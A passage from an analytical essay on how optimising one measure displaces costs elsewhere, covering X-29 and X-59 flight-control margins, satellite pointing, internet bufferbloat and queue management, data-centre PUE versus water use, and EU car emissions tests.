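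The actual phase margin can be larger than the one the formula guarantees, so the formula alone does not prove that 45 degrees was out of reach. Stein also worked out a realistic control loop close to the ideal curve, with a phase margin of 35 degrees. None of the design teams found an acceptable controller either, and the aircraft flew only with special relief from the specification.

The teams took a long time to accept this. They had used automated design methods, which produced controllers without showing how little room the hardware left. According to Stein, they "argued for years", sometimes heatedly, about what one team or another was doing wrong. Stein believed a short calculation with Bode's integral at the start would have prevented the argument. This is one participant's recollection, but Stein's account of the source of the confusion is credible because Stein's own company was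 among those that missed the limit.

### NASA's reanalysis and the X-59

Grauer's *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* checked Stein's estimate against detailed NASA models of the X-29. As expected, phase margins fell as p increased. They were 46 to 49 degrees where p was about 1.5 rad/s, 39 to 45 degrees at about 3 rad/s, and 35 degrees at just over 5 rad/s.

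Grauer agreed with Stein that the available bandwidth was 40 rad/s but disagreed about the cause. Stein had attributed the limit to fuselage bending and the speed of the flight computer. NASA's documents show that the structure began to flex only at about 70 rad/s and that the computer was fast enough. The main constraint was the actuators, which began to lag at about 20 rad/s. The control software partly offset this lag with lead compensation, which reacts to how quickly a signal is changing and so acts earlier.

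In one of the models, the basic loop had an available bandwidth of about 25 rad/s. This fell to 16 when Grauer included the pitch sensor and filters, and rose to 40 with lead compensation. The integral was 9.5872 in all three versions, which is π times that model's p of 3.05. Better software could not reduce this total, but it could spread it over a wider range of frequencies. Stein had described the available bandwidth as a property of the hardware alone, but Grauer's evidence is convincing that software affects it too.

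The correction also weakens Stein's claim that a quick calculation would have settled the argument. Grauer notes that an engineer working before the control software existed should probably have used the actuators' 20 rad/s. The formula would then have guaranteed a phase margin of only 19 degrees. That figure would have been a useful warning, but it was far too pessimistic for the aircraft that eventually flew.

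Grauer then applied the method to NASA's X-59, a supersonic research aircraft shaped to reduce its sonic boom to a quiet thump. At worst it is about half as unstable as the X-29, with p near 3.1 rad/s. But its structure begins to flex at about 33 rad/s, roughly half the X-29's figure, so it is not much easier to control. Early in the project, engineers found the generic military margins hard to meet in some flight conditions and worked out lower requirements suited to this aircraft and its mission.

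Stein's formula did not predict the X-59's robustness well. With an available bandwidth of 25 rad/s, a plausible guess from the hardware, it gave lower peak sensitivities than detailed models of 203 flight conditions generally showed. Yet Grauer calculated the margins directly from those models and found them acceptable, with phase margins of roughly 30 to 45 degrees at most flight conditions. Grauer concludes that Stein's formula offers insight but is too imprecise for design.

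The X-59 first flew faster than sound on 5 June 2026, according to Hatfield's *NASA's X-59 Aircraft Flies Supersonic for First Time* (2026). dpa-AFX's *NASA's Quiet Supersonic Plane Builds Momentum Through 25th Flight* reports that after 25 flights the aircraft's behaviour closely matched the simulations, with no unexpected instability. This is good evidence for the models but less evidence of the value of the missing margin, which matters mainly when several things differ from the model at once.

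### Satellites that point better with weaker control

Engineers have used the same reasoning to undo a displaced cost on satellites. They commonly tune a satellite's pointing controls by raising the bandwidth (the range of frequencies over which the controller responds strongly) as far as the stability margins allow, which makes bandwidth a proxy for accurate pointing.

In *What's New is What's Old*, Ruth, Lebsock and Dennehy describe how engineers tuned the controller on SORCE, a NASA satellite launched in 2003 to measure the Sun's radiation. The engineers first raised the controller's bandwidth as far as they could while keeping stability margins of about 8 decibels and 45 degrees. Simulations showed that noise from the star trackers, the cameras used to measure where the satellite is pointing, was now causing the pointing errors. The controller was amplifying this noise because it lay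 at frequencies where the sensitivity was above 1. Halving the bandwidth made the pointing much more accurate and raised the margins to 15 decibels and 60 degrees. When Ruth and colleagues wrote the paper, SORCE had flown with a reduced bandwidth for seven years and was meeting all its scientific requirements.

The designers of NuSTAR, an X-ray telescope, made a similar choice before launch when they picked a lower-gain controller, which reacts less strongly to errors. A higher-gain controller did somewhat better against slow disturbances but much worse against a strong disturbance at about 0.1 cycles per second.

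Ruth and colleagues also use a model of a reaction wheel, a spinning wheel that turns a satellite, to show how robustness falls as bandwidth rises. Raising the bandwidth from 50% to 150% of its nominal value in equal steps gave peak sensitivities of 1.34, 1.58, 1.92, 2.43 and 3.29. Each step raised the peak by more than the last, as the resource models predict for a system under increasing optimisation pressure. The phase margin fell from 61 to 26 degrees.

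The theorem fixes the total area under the curve, but not the total harm, because amplification matters only at frequencies where there is a disturbance to amplify or where it leaves the system too close to instability. SORCE's engineers could not avoid the waterbed effect, but they could move the amplification away from the frequencies where the noise was.

### Where the theorem stops

The trade-off is unavoidable only if the hardware and control software stay the same. Doubling the X-29's available bandwidth to 80 rad/s would have raised the guaranteed phase margin to about 45 degrees. Stein's rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times p, but the X-29's was less than seven times p. Ruth and colleagues recommend that engineers who need a better trade-off improve the vehicle itself, for instance with faster actuators, higher sampling rates or tighter control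 of the centre of gravity.

Some control loops fall outside the theorem's conditions. *The Waterbed Effect on Quasiperiodic Disturbance Observer* (Muramatsu, 2025) analyses a controller that uses time delays to cancel disturbances that nearly repeat themselves. Its integral is negative, and with suitable settings it suppresses those disturbances without amplifying any others. This result depends on a loop response that falls only in inverse proportion to frequency, and the standard integral contains the same negative term for any such loop. The response of physical hardware usually falls faster than this at very high frequencies, which brings the trade-off back, although the amplification may then be slight or occur where it does little harm.

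Real aircraft also depart from the theorem in a more dangerous way, because they are not fully linear. Control surfaces can move only so fast, so they lag further behind when a large command requires faster movement. This lag effectively reduces the available bandwidth just when the aircraft needs it. A prototype of Saab's Gripen fighter, about half as unstable as the X-29, crashed in February 1989 after oscillations involving this kind of lag. Engineers redesigned the control software, but another Gripen crashed in 1993 for similar reasons. Stein's formula assumes small movements, so it can understate how much instability reduces robustness.

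The X-29 also differs from most cases of displacement because nobody was pursuing a faulty metric. Efficient flight and precise control were real goals, and the specification included the margins. The teams mistakenly believed they could have all of these at once. The aircraft was allowed to fly with margins below the specification as an accepted trade-off, and engineers watched those margins closely. During the early test flights, engineers on the ground calculated the control loop's response from radioed flight data, according to *Dynamic stability and handling qualities tests on a highly augmented, statically unstable airplane*.

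The designers of the X-29's first control software favoured robustness over handling, as Bosworth and Cox (1989) explain in *A Design Procedure for the Handling Qualities Optimization of the X-29A Aircraft*. They did not yet trust their models, so they limited how sharply the aircraft could pitch, and pilots found it sluggish. Once flight tests had improved the models, Bosworth and Cox used an optimisation program to find settings that gave a quicker response. The program scored each design, with lower scores being better, and effectively enforced minimum stability margins by adding 10,000 points if the gain margin fell below 6 decibels or the phase margin below 40 degrees.

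## Internet buffers: fewer lost packets, longer delays

Delays built up on home internet connections in the 2000s because manufacturers had given modems and routers large memories to reduce data loss. Data sometimes waited in those memories for more than a second. These delays were much easier to avoid than the X-29's loss of safety margin, which its designers could not have fully recovered without changing the aircraft.

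### How a large buffer fills

The internet carries data in packets, usually of up to 1,500 bytes. When packets reach a router or modem faster than it can send them on, they wait in memory called a buffer. Once the buffer is full, the device discards new packets. Packets queue at the slowest link on the path, which for a home connection is often the modem's uplink.

Computers sending data over the internet use lost packets as a sign of congestion. Most data travels under a set of rules called TCP (Transmission Control Protocol), in which the receiving computer acknowledges what it receives. The sender limits how much unacknowledged data can be in transit and keeps raising the limit until a packet goes missing. It then cuts the limit, by half in the classic version of TCP.

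Suppose an uplink carries 1 Mbit/s and the round trip takes 100 milliseconds when there is no queue. To keep the link busy, the sender must have 1 Mbit/s × 0.1 s, or 12.5 kilobytes, in transit. Engineers call this the bandwidth-delay product, and the traditional advice was to make the buffer the same size. With that buffer, the first packet is lost when about 25 kilobytes are in transit. The sender then halves its limit on data in transit to 12.5 kilobytes, which is still just enough to keep the link busy.

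A full 256-kilobyte buffer on the same link takes about two seconds to drain. The sender detects no loss until about 270 kilobytes are in transit, and even after it halves its limit on data in transit, about a second's worth remains in the queue. The delay therefore swings between one and two seconds, but the link carries no more data than it did with a buffer one-twentieth the size.

Everything leaving the home joins the same queue. One person's upload can therefore ruin another's video call.

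### Why manufacturers made buffers so large

Buffers on the early internet were too small. They overflowed, computers resent the lost packets, and in 1986 the repeats clogged a large part of the network. Engineers responded by changing TCP and campaigning for bigger buffers. Gettys and Nichols argue in *Bufferbloat* (2012) that this experience biased later advice towards large buffers.

Buffers also grew because memory became cheap and, according to Nichols and Jacobson's *Controlling Queue Delay* (2012), because of a "more is better" mentality. Chirichella, Rossi and colleagues say in *Passive bufferbloat measurement exploiting transport layer information* that manufacturers wanted to prevent losses on Wi-Fi, cable and telephone-line connections. A single device had to work at many speeds, and a buffer that suited the fastest was far too large for the slowest. Many Wi-Fi drivers, for example,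 could hold 256 packets, which take about three seconds to send at 1 Mbit/s.

These accounts of manufacturers' motives come from network researchers, but Netflix observed the trade-off itself when it compared two buffer sizes. It gave one group of servers a 25-megabyte router buffer and another group a 500-megabyte buffer, and divided the traffic equally between them. During congested hours, the larger buffer lost fewer packets but caused longer delays. Netflix cautioned that this was not a randomised experiment. The smaller buffer could improve playback as well as shorten delays. At one site, cutting the buffer from 500 to 25 megabytes reduced the number of viewing sessions that paused to reload by 15.6%, though a buffer could also be too small.

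### The diagnosis

Jim Gettys, who coined the word "bufferbloat" for excessively large and frequently full buffers, found the problem at home. While he was copying 20 gigabytes of files to a computer at MIT, the round-trip time rose from less than 10 ms to more than 1.2 seconds, and web browsing became painful. The problem went away almost as soon as he paused the copy, which explained why it had always disappeared when he stopped work to look for it.

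The uplink was delivering the full 2 Mbit/s that Gettys expected, but about 500 kilobytes were in transit on a path that needed only 2.5 kilobytes to run at full speed. Overbuffering also slows TCP's reaction to congestion. Gettys and Nichols calculate that TCP takes a hundred times as long to react on a link with ten times too much buffering.

They also cite two larger sets of measurements. In 2007, researchers tested nearly 2,000 cable and DSL (telephone-line) connections in Europe and North America. Queues on DSL uplinks frequently exceeded 600 ms, and those on cable uplinks generally exceeded one second. The second set, published in 2010, came from 130,000 sessions of Netalyzr, a diagnostic tool that volunteers ran in their web browsers. Netalyzr sent data faster than the connection could carry it and estimated the buffer's size from the increase in delay. The most common sizes on cable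 connections were 128 and 256 kilobytes. The test lasted at most five seconds, too short to fill some buffers, so it probably underestimated the problem.

Ordinary speed tests missed the delay from full buffers because they measured throughput, the amount of data delivered per second. Those that also measured delay did so while the connection was otherwise idle. In an example from *When the Queue Lies*, a UC Santa Barbara lecture, filling the 100-packet buffer on a 10 Mbit/s link raises the delay from 15 to 135 ms, while the measured bandwidth stays at 10 Mbit/s. Many tests also ended before filling the buffer, which could take ten seconds. People with slow connections often concluded that they needed more bandwidth.

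### How often the delays occurred

In January 2013, *Comments on Bufferbloat*, by the network researcher Mark Allman, objected that these measurements showed how long queues could get, not how long they usually were. Over 14 months, Allman instead recorded ordinary traffic between about 90 homes with very fast fibre connections and 118,000 computers elsewhere. For each pair of computers, he used the shortest round trip within an hour as the baseline and counted any extra time as queueing.

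The median added delay was about 45 ms for computers on residential connections and 1 ms for the rest. Fewer than 1% of packets had more than a second of added delay. These figures are lower limits, because a queue that lasted the whole hour would have raised the baseline too.

A researcher's post in a mailing-list discussion, *Do we have buffer bloat on edge routers or on core routers?*, reported a similar result from passive measurements of about 60 million addresses. Excessive delays were rare, partly because people seldom kept their uplinks busy for long. Wustner, Teixeira and Chandrashekar (2014) point out that most earlier studies measured the worst case by trying to fill the buffer.

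The two kinds of study are compatible because home equipment capable of causing severe delays was widespread, but the delays were occasional. Allman was right that their infrequency matters when engineers use bufferbloat to argue against changes to TCP. But counting packets understates the harm to people, because the delays cluster in the minutes when somebody is uploading. A household whose connection works well 99% of the time may still lose every video call that coincides with a backup.

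### Discarding packets sooner

The standard remedy is active queue management (AQM), in which a device discards or marks a few packets before its buffer is full, so that senders slow down earlier. Van Jacobson and Sally Floyd published the first well-known version, Random Early Detection, in 1993. It needed expert tuning, and bad settings could make a network perform worse, so many operators left it turned off.

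It also judged congestion by the length of the queue, which is a poor guide to delay. A queue of 256 kilobytes takes two seconds to drain at 1 Mbit/s but about 20 ms at 100 Mbit/s. *Why Control Delay?* (Nichols, 2023) argues that devices should control the delay itself, since that is what users notice.

CoDel (short for "controlled delay"), which Nichols and Jacobson introduced in 2012, does this in five steps.

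1. The device records when each packet joins the queue.
2. When a packet reaches the front, the device calculates how long it waited.
3. The device checks whether the shortest wait over 100 ms was more than 5 ms. A brief burst passes this check because the queue soon empties. A queue that never clears does not.
4. If the shortest wait was too long, the device discards a packet, which prompts a sender to slow down. While waits remain too long, it discards further packets at shorter and shorter intervals.
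5. It stops once the wait falls below 5 ms.

*Controlled Delay Active Queue Management* (Nichols, Jacobson and colleagues, 2016) states that CoDel needs no configuration in normal use. Its settings are times, not quantities of data, so the same settings work at very different speeds.

FQ-CoDel adds a separate queue for each flow of traffic, such as a download or a call. By default it sorts flows into 1,024 queues, takes roughly one full-sized packet from each busy queue in turn, and applies CoDel to every queue. A call's small packets no longer wait behind somebody else's upload. Linux includes both CoDel and FQ-CoDel, and many home routers use software based on Linux.

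The best comparison comes from the American cable company Comcast, which used a related method called PIE. *Improving Latency with Active Queue Management (AQM) During COVID-19* (Flickinger, Klatsky and colleagues, 2021) compared two versions of the same modem, only one of which had AQM switched on for uploads. In more than 26,000 tests in late 2020, the modems filled their uplinks and measured the delay. The delay was mostly 15 to 30 ms with AQM and averaged roughly 250 ms without it.

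Comcast did not assign the modems at random, and two manufacturers made them with different chips, so AQM may not explain the whole difference. But the modems without AQM already had a setting that limited their buffers, so the comparison may understate AQM's benefit over a modem with no such limit.

Flickinger and colleagues say that AQM does not reduce overall throughput, which is consistent with the arithmetic for the 1 Mbit/s link. Most of the delay could therefore be removed with almost no loss of throughput. In *300+ms of hotel wifi bufferbloat* (2015), the network researcher Srikanth Sundaresan similarly judged that megabyte-sized buffers in homes and hotels gave a single TCP flow a minuscule gain in performance, which did not justify the possible delay for everyone else.

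Delays have fallen across the United States too. *Where Has the Time Gone?* (Schnitzer, Reed and Gandhi, 2024) analysed tests that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ran from thousands of homes between 2011 and 2023. The median of the longest round trip in each ten-second upload test fell from 950 ms in late 2011 to 120 ms in mid-2023, although the worst 5% still reached 600 ms or more. AQM isn't the only cause, since faster uplinks also empty a buffer of a given size sooner.

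Measuring the delay probably did much to get the problem fixed. John Nagle drew attention to the effects of large buffers in 1985, but little changed in home equipment until Gettys and others measured the delay. Comcast began funding work on CoDel in 2012, after talks with Gettys, and in 2014 the cable industry made AQM mandatory in its new modem standard. This history comes from Comcast's own engineers. Besides measurements, operators needed a method they could switch on without expert tuning.

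### L4S and the remaining trade-off

A newer set of standards, L4S (Low Latency, Low Loss, Scalable Throughput), replaces most of the deliberate losses with explicit warnings. An application marks its packets to show that it will slow down promptly. When a queue starts to form, the network changes the mark on some of those packets, and the receiver reports this to the sender. The application's packets use a separate short queue but share the same capacity as other traffic, so marking them does not give the application extra bandwidth.

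Because a warning destroys no data, the network can send many more of them. *ISP Dual Queue Networking Deployment Observations* (Livingood, 2026) compares two kinds of sender on a 100 Mbit/s connection with a 50 ms round trip. Cubic, the most common version of TCP, gets a congestion signal about every 740 ms, while an L4S sender gets one every 12.5 ms and can make much smaller corrections.

Livingood, who works for Comcast, reports that AQM on downloads cut the delay under load in the company's network from about 65 to 33 ms at the 99th percentile (the level that only 1% of readings exceed). The L4S queue reduced the delay to about 18 ms for traffic that used it. The cable link alone adds 13 to 17 ms even when idle, so little of the remaining delay can be removed.

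Comcast began offering L4S to customers in early 2025, according to *A DualPI2 Module for Mahimahi* (2026), and had installed it in more than ten million homes by January 2026. T-Mobile has started to add it to its American 5G network. Broadband Breakfast's *Spectrum Creates Ultra-Low-Latency Internet* (2026) reported that Charter, another large cable company, was introducing it in May 2026. Applications and servers must also support L4S, so a connection that offers it does not speed up everything.

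One recent test suggests that some networks still have to choose between high throughput and low delay, although Livingood argues that they no longer do. In *Fake It No More*, Alioua, Xi and colleagues (2026) sent video over a simulated mobile connection, using a sending method called SCReAM. L4S reduced the 95th-percentile queueing delay by 35% in the median run, but the sender's throughput fell by 42%. The resource models predict this pattern once a system has used up its slack. However, the test covered a single scenario with one sending method, and a better method might recover some of the lost throughput.

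### Measuring delay under load

Several speed tests now include a counter-metric, the delay while the connection is busy. *Characterizing the Impact of Active Queue Management on Speed Test Measurements* (Ray, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. The testing company Ookla reports how much the round-trip time increases under load. Apple counts how many round trips fit into a minute while the connection is full, so a higher score is better.

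A participant at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, ran Apple's test in July 2025 and posted the result in the IETF (2025) chat log. The connection could download at 133 Mbit/s. A round trip took 28 ms when the connection was idle and 811 ms under load, or 73 round trips a minute.

Scores from different tests are not interchangeable because there is no standard way to create the load or summarise the delays. The queueing method also affects the measured speed. In laboratory tests with competing downloads, Ray and colleagues found that FQ-CoDel's equal sharing reduced the speed available to each flow and made the results much more variable. A low measured speed on such a link may mean only that the test was sharing capacity with other traffic.

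A test run from inside a home can include queues in the customer's own router, so Schnitzer and colleagues prefer idle delay for judging whether an internet provider meets a legal standard. Idle delay is fairer to the provider, but it misses bufferbloat. Some FCC subsidies require 95% of round trips to take no more than 100 ms. In July 2023, 95% of idle tests on cable connections had a longest round trip of 71 ms or less, compared with 767 ms or less for 95% of tests during uploads.

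## Data centres: electricity ratios and water

The main efficiency measure for data centres leaves out water, much as internet speed tests left out delay for years. It includes the electricity used for cooling, and operators can often save some of that electricity by evaporating water. This trade-off is well documented, but there is much less evidence that operators used more water because they were trying to improve the measure.

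### PUE and WUE

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the total electricity a data centre uses divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.2, each kilowatt-hour of computing needs another 0.2 for cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply. The lowest possible PUE is 1. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the number of litres of water the site uses for each kilowatt-hour of computing. The Green Grid, an industry group, proposed PUE in 2007 and WUE in 2011.

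Evaporative cooling lowers PUE and raises WUE. In a typical cooling tower, warm water from the building falls through a stream of outside air, and some of the water evaporates, which cools the rest. Evaporating a litre removes about 0.67 kWh of heat, so a site that removed all its heat this way would evaporate about 1.5 litres for every kilowatt-hour it used.

The main alternatives are chillers and dry coolers. A chiller is a refrigeration machine whose compressor uses a lot of electricity. A dry cooler blows outside air over pipes of warm liquid. It uses little electricity in cool weather but cannot cool the liquid below the temperature of the air. Evaporation can cool it further unless the air is saturated, so a site with a cooling tower needs its chillers less often.

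### When the ratio misleads

PUE can get worse when a site uses less electricity. Suppose a site uses 10 MW for computing and 2 MW for overhead, giving a PUE of 1.20. The operator installs more efficient servers that do the same work with 8 MW. Overhead falls only to 1.8 MW, because some of it does not depend on server load. Total consumption falls from 12 MW to 9.8 MW, but PUE rises to 1.225.

Server fans cause a similar problem, because their electricity counts as computing although they only cool. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) describes three standard places to meter computing electricity. The strictest, at the input to the computing equipment, excludes losses in the building's power supply but still includes server fans, which draw power through the same input. Suppose 1 MW of the original 10 MW went to server fans, and the operator replaces them with liquid cooling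 whose pumps, outside the servers, use 0.5 MW. Total consumption falls from 12 to 11.5 MW, but PUE rises from 1.20 to 1.28.

The error can also be in the opposite direction. Warmer coolant saves electricity on cooling, but hotter chips leak more current and so use more power. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026) combines measurements of this effect with weather data from 57 cities. With evaporative cooling, total electricity use was lowest when the coolant entered the racks at 31°C in Hong Kong and 21°C in San Francisco. Above these temperatures, the cooling part of PUE kept improving while total consumption rose. An operator in San Francisco who set the temperature by PUE alone would therefore save electricity on cooling but use even more on computing, where PUE treats it as useful work. This is a modelled result for current chips, and better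 chip cooling could shrink the effect.

### How large the trade-off is

Estimates of how much electricity evaporative cooling saves vary widely, partly because they measure different things. A Google executive told Axios (*Google pushes water standards amid data center backlash*, 2026) that air cooling uses 10% more energy than evaporative cooling on average, and about 20% more on a hot day. Amazon says that chillers typically need 25% to 35% more electricity, but does not specify whether that figure is for the cooling system or the whole site. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) reports that evaporation cuts peak summer cooling power by 25% to 35% compared with dry cooling. This is compatible with Google's smaller figure, because cooling is only part of a site's consumption.

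Dry cooling's electricity penalty may disappear in many climates. Zhang and colleagues modelled liquid-cooled servers in 19 climate zones, at each whole-degree coolant temperature from 20°C to 50°C. Dry cooling had a lower PUE than evaporative cooling in 75.6% of the combinations, though the medians were close, at 1.075 for dry cooling and 1.083 for evaporative. A fan's power rises with the cube of its speed, so a dry cooler uses very little electricity when its fans can turn slowly, while the modelled cooling towers had to keep their spray pumps running.

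The calculation weights coolant temperatures of 25°C and 50°C equally, and dry cooling does best when the coolant is warm, so the result does not mean that dry cooling would be better at three-quarters of real sites. To avoid chillers almost all year in every climate zone, dry cooling needed coolant at 49°C, while evaporative cooling needed only 33°C. Evaporative cooling also kept its advantage over a wider range of temperatures in dry climates, where it used the most water.

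Data from operating sites support the same conclusion. Uptime Institute's *Dry cooling energy performance can rival evaporative cooling* (2026) found that well-designed dry systems can match the PUE of evaporative systems in all but the hottest and coldest climates. Design, operating discipline and the use of outside air instead of chillers mattered more than the type of cooling.

Some of Microsoft's older figures fit a simple trade-off. Its Arizona sites had a PUE of 1.18 and a WUE of 1.63, while those in Singapore had 1.34 and 0.01. But its Iowa sites, at 1.16 and 0.14, did better on both measures than its Illinois sites, at 1.35 and 0.74. The two states have similar climates, so the difference probably reflects the buildings more than the weather, and the Illinois sites had slack in the sense used in the resource models.

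In some more recent averages, both measures moved in the same direction. Between the years ending in June 2024 and June 2025, Microsoft's PUE in Asia Pacific rose from 1.25 to 1.28 and its WUE from 0.03 to 0.25. Microsoft expects both ratios to improve as its data centres fill up.

*Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, an analysis on the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey's website, compared the 13 operators, out of the 20 largest, that publish both measures. Meta had the best combined result, followed by Amazon's cloud business, which paid for the research. The analysis suggests that companies do better when they control both the servers and the building, but it does not separate this effect from those of climate and site age. The WUE figures are not fully comparable, because some operators count all the water they take in and others count only the water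 they do not return.

### Using less water, or none

Operators can save a lot of water by evaporating it only when they need to. In Zhang and colleagues' model, towers that switched to evaporation whenever the air was above 1°C had a median WUE of 1.21. Raising the threshold to 20°C cut the median to 0.37, and 30°C cut it to 0.03. Amazon evaporates water only above about 29°C and reports a WUE of 0.12 for 2025.

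Amazon achieved this partly by letting its servers run hotter. The hotter of two identical data centres on one campus used about half as much water as the other. Amazon reports that failures did not increase, but it does not say how much electricity the servers used. If their fans had to run faster, the extra power would count as computing and make both PUE and WUE look better.

Hybrid systems combine dry and evaporative cooling. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* describes a two-year trial by NREL, an American government energy laboratory, in which adding a dry cooler cut on-site WUE from 1.27 to 0.70 with no loss of energy performance.

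Other designs evaporate no water. Microsoft's *Sustainable by design* (2024) announced one that circulates the same liquid between servers and chillers, saving more than 125 million litres a year at each data centre. Microsoft acknowledged that replacing evaporation with chillers would raise PUE. It expected warmer coolant to limit the effect to a "nominal increase" in annual energy use, but gave no number. The first full sites will not open until late 2027, so the actual increase is still uncertain.

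Nvidia's latest servers accept coolant at 45°C, which often makes chillers unnecessary. According to Zhang and colleagues, dry coolers alone could supply liquid at that temperature at least 99.5% of the time across 77% of the world's land. SlashGear's *Nvidia's New Data Centers Run Way Hotter Than You'd Expect* notes that data centres in places as hot as Arizona would still need chillers. Zhang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the chips use more power at 45°C.

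Operators often describe such systems as "closed loop", but a closed loop can still use water. Masanet points out that some cooling towers keep their coolant in sealed pipes and spray water over the outside of the pipes. Filling the pipes takes much less water. Masanet estimates 0.5 to 1.5 million litres for one closed loop at a 100 MW site, about what three to eight American homes use indoors in a year.

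### Whether pursuing PUE raised water use

The evidence does not establish that pursuing a better PUE caused higher water use. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) says that data centres often achieve an exceptional PUE through evaporative cooling towers. Evaporative cooling does improve PUE, but the causal test for displacement also requires evidence that operators chose it for that reason. A good study would compare similar sites in the same climate before and after their owners adopted a PUE target.

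Uptime Institute provides some support for the causal claim. It says water use rarely appears in the benchmarking data that shape the industry's decisions, so some operators may well have overlooked it. But operators also pay for electricity, so they would have had a reason to choose evaporative cooling even without PUE. Masanet lists climate, available space, and the cost and availability of energy and water among the main influences on design.

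Google says openly that it accepts a larger water footprint in some places to save energy and carbon, and that it uses air cooling or recycled water where the local source is at high risk. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* gives its PUE as 1.09 in 2025, against an average of 1.54 in an industry survey. Its WUE was 1.15, nearly ten times Amazon's, according to TechRadar's *Amazon reveals exactly how much water its data centers used last year*. Although these figures resemble displacement, the company has accepted the trade-off, though residents who share the water supply may see it differently.

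Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that Google's water consumption rose by 34% in 2025, to 10.9 billion gallons, while its electricity use rose by 37%. Water use per unit of electricity therefore fell by about 2%, so the increase came from growth and is not evidence of displacement either.

Conversely, a water target can increase electricity use. Equinix, which runs data centres, warns in *The Sustainability Stack* (2026) that an aggressive WUE target may raise PUE, because the quickest way to meet the target is to stop using evaporative cooling.

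### Water at the power station

WUE normally stops at the edge of the site, but many power stations also evaporate water. Masanet's formula for estimating water use adds the two. For each kilowatt-hour of computing,

total water = WUE + PUE × W,

where W is the number of litres used to generate each kilowatt-hour the site consumes. Switching to dry cooling reduces total water use only if the fall in WUE is greater than the rise in PUE multiplied by W.

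*Data Center Cooling Choices Shift Water Impacts Across the Grid* (Alston, Love and Haider, 2026) models this for a hypothetical site in Michigan with 200 MW of computing. It calculates which power stations would respond to the extra demand in each hour of a year. The hybrid system uses outside air when it is cool and dry enough, and a water-cooled chiller otherwise.

| Cooling | Electricity (TWh) | Water on site (million m³) | Water at power stations (million m³) | Total water (million m³) |
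|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water-cooled chiller | 3.08 | 6.45 | 4.48 | 10.93 |
| Hybrid | 2.76 | 3.20 | 3.98 | 7.19 |
| Air-cooled chiller | 4.06 | 0.21 | 5.91 | 6.12 |

Moving from a water-cooled to an air-cooled chiller cut on-site water use by 97%. Electricity use rose by 32%, as did water use at power stations, so total water use fell by only 44%. Counting only on-site water would have greatly overstated the saving.

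These figures probably exaggerate the electricity penalty at a modern site. Alston and colleagues used worst-case performance for both chillers, which implies PUEs of about 1.76 and 2.32. They also used the best figures in the range for the hybrid system whenever it ran on outside air, which favours that system in the comparison.

The result also depends on the grid. W is about 1.5 litres in this model, and the air-cooled chiller would use more water in total only if W exceeded about 6.4 litres. Masanet found American averages between 1.11 and 7.6 litres in published studies, and the highest would reverse the conclusion. With an electricity penalty of 10%, as Google reports, dry cooling would save water on almost any grid.

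Much of the disagreement about W comes from hydropower, because reservoirs lose water to evaporation. In one American dataset that Masanet cites, attributing all of this evaporation to electricity gives 84 litres per kilowatt-hour. Counting only the extra evaporation since the dam was built, and dividing it equally among the reservoir's uses, gives 4.3 litres. Alston and colleagues used zero, reasoning that generating more power hardly changes how much a reservoir evaporates. Zero seems right for assessing one more data centre, though not a new dam.

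The harm done by water use depends on where and when it happens, so even a correct total does not measure it. In a second scenario, Alston and colleagues modelled three data centres proposed for Michigan, with a combined maximum demand of 4,625 MW. In one river basin far from the sites, power stations alone raised the share of available water that people consume from 4.4% to about 5.9%. The model divides Michigan's grid into only four regions, so the exact locations of such increases are uncertain. Many data centres are in drier places. According to Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026), two-thirds of new American data-centre construction since 2022 has been in areas that already had high water stress.

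Annual figures also don't show demand on the hottest days, when evaporative cooling needs the most water and dry cooling needs the most extra electricity. WaterTechOnline's *Data center cooling plans require peak water estimates* describes a study led by researchers at UC Riverside, which found that daily water demand from evaporative cooling can reach six to ten times its average. The researchers suggest that data centres use evaporative cooling when the power grid is under strain and dry cooling when the water supply is.

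## Vehicle emissions: laboratory tests and road use

European carmakers have a stronger reason to improve their official numbers than data-centre operators have to improve PUE. The European Union limits the average carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of the new cars each maker sells, as measured in a laboratory. *Good on Paper* (LeRaffl, 2026) puts the limit for 2025 to 2029 at 93.6 grams per kilometre, with adjustments for each maker. A maker that exceeds its limit pays €95 per gram per kilometre for every new car it sells. If it sold a million cars and exceeded the limit by 5 grams per kilometre, it would owe €475 million.

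### From a driving cycle to one number

In the laboratory, a car's wheels turn on rollers while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds, called a driving cycle. The rollers simulate air and road resistance. Equipment collects the exhaust to measure CO2 in grams per kilometre. Because every car follows the same schedule, buyers and regulators can compare the results, but the results cover only the conditions in the schedule.

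Europe's old test cycle, the NEDC (New European Driving Cycle), lasted just under 20 minutes and covered 11 km at an average of about 34 km/h. Its rules allowed manufacturers to lower a car's official emissions figure without changing the car they sold. They could start the test with a fully charged battery, so the engine did not have to recharge it. They could set the rollers' resistance from measurements of a car with low-friction tyres on a very smooth track. They could then declare a value up to 4% below the measured one.

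Other changes helped on the road, but less than in the test. A stop-start system switches the engine off when the car is stationary, which was about 24% of the time in the old cycle. If an engine burns 0.6 litres an hour when idling, eliminating all of that idling would cut the official figure by roughly 10 g/km. The same system would save about 4 g/km in the newer WLTP (Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure), which is longer and faster and has fewer stops, and nothing on a clear motorway.

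### The gap under two tests

In *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*, Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) of the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, measured the percentage by which cars' CO2 emissions on the road exceed their official laboratory values. For older cars, they used fuel records that German drivers had entered on a website. Under the old test, this gap grew from 4% for cars from 2001 to about 37% for cars from 2016. An earlier ICCT study, reported by CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017), found that less than half of the official reduction in emissions since 2001 had happened on the road.

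Changes in how people drive can't explain most of the growth in the gap. The WLTP began to replace the old test in 2017, and the gap for cars tested under it in 2018 was only about 8%, although largely the same people were driving on the same roads. The gap had grown mostly because the old test had become a worse guide to road emissions. Road emissions still fell, though by much less than the official figures, so the growing gap is not by itself evidence of a displaced cost.

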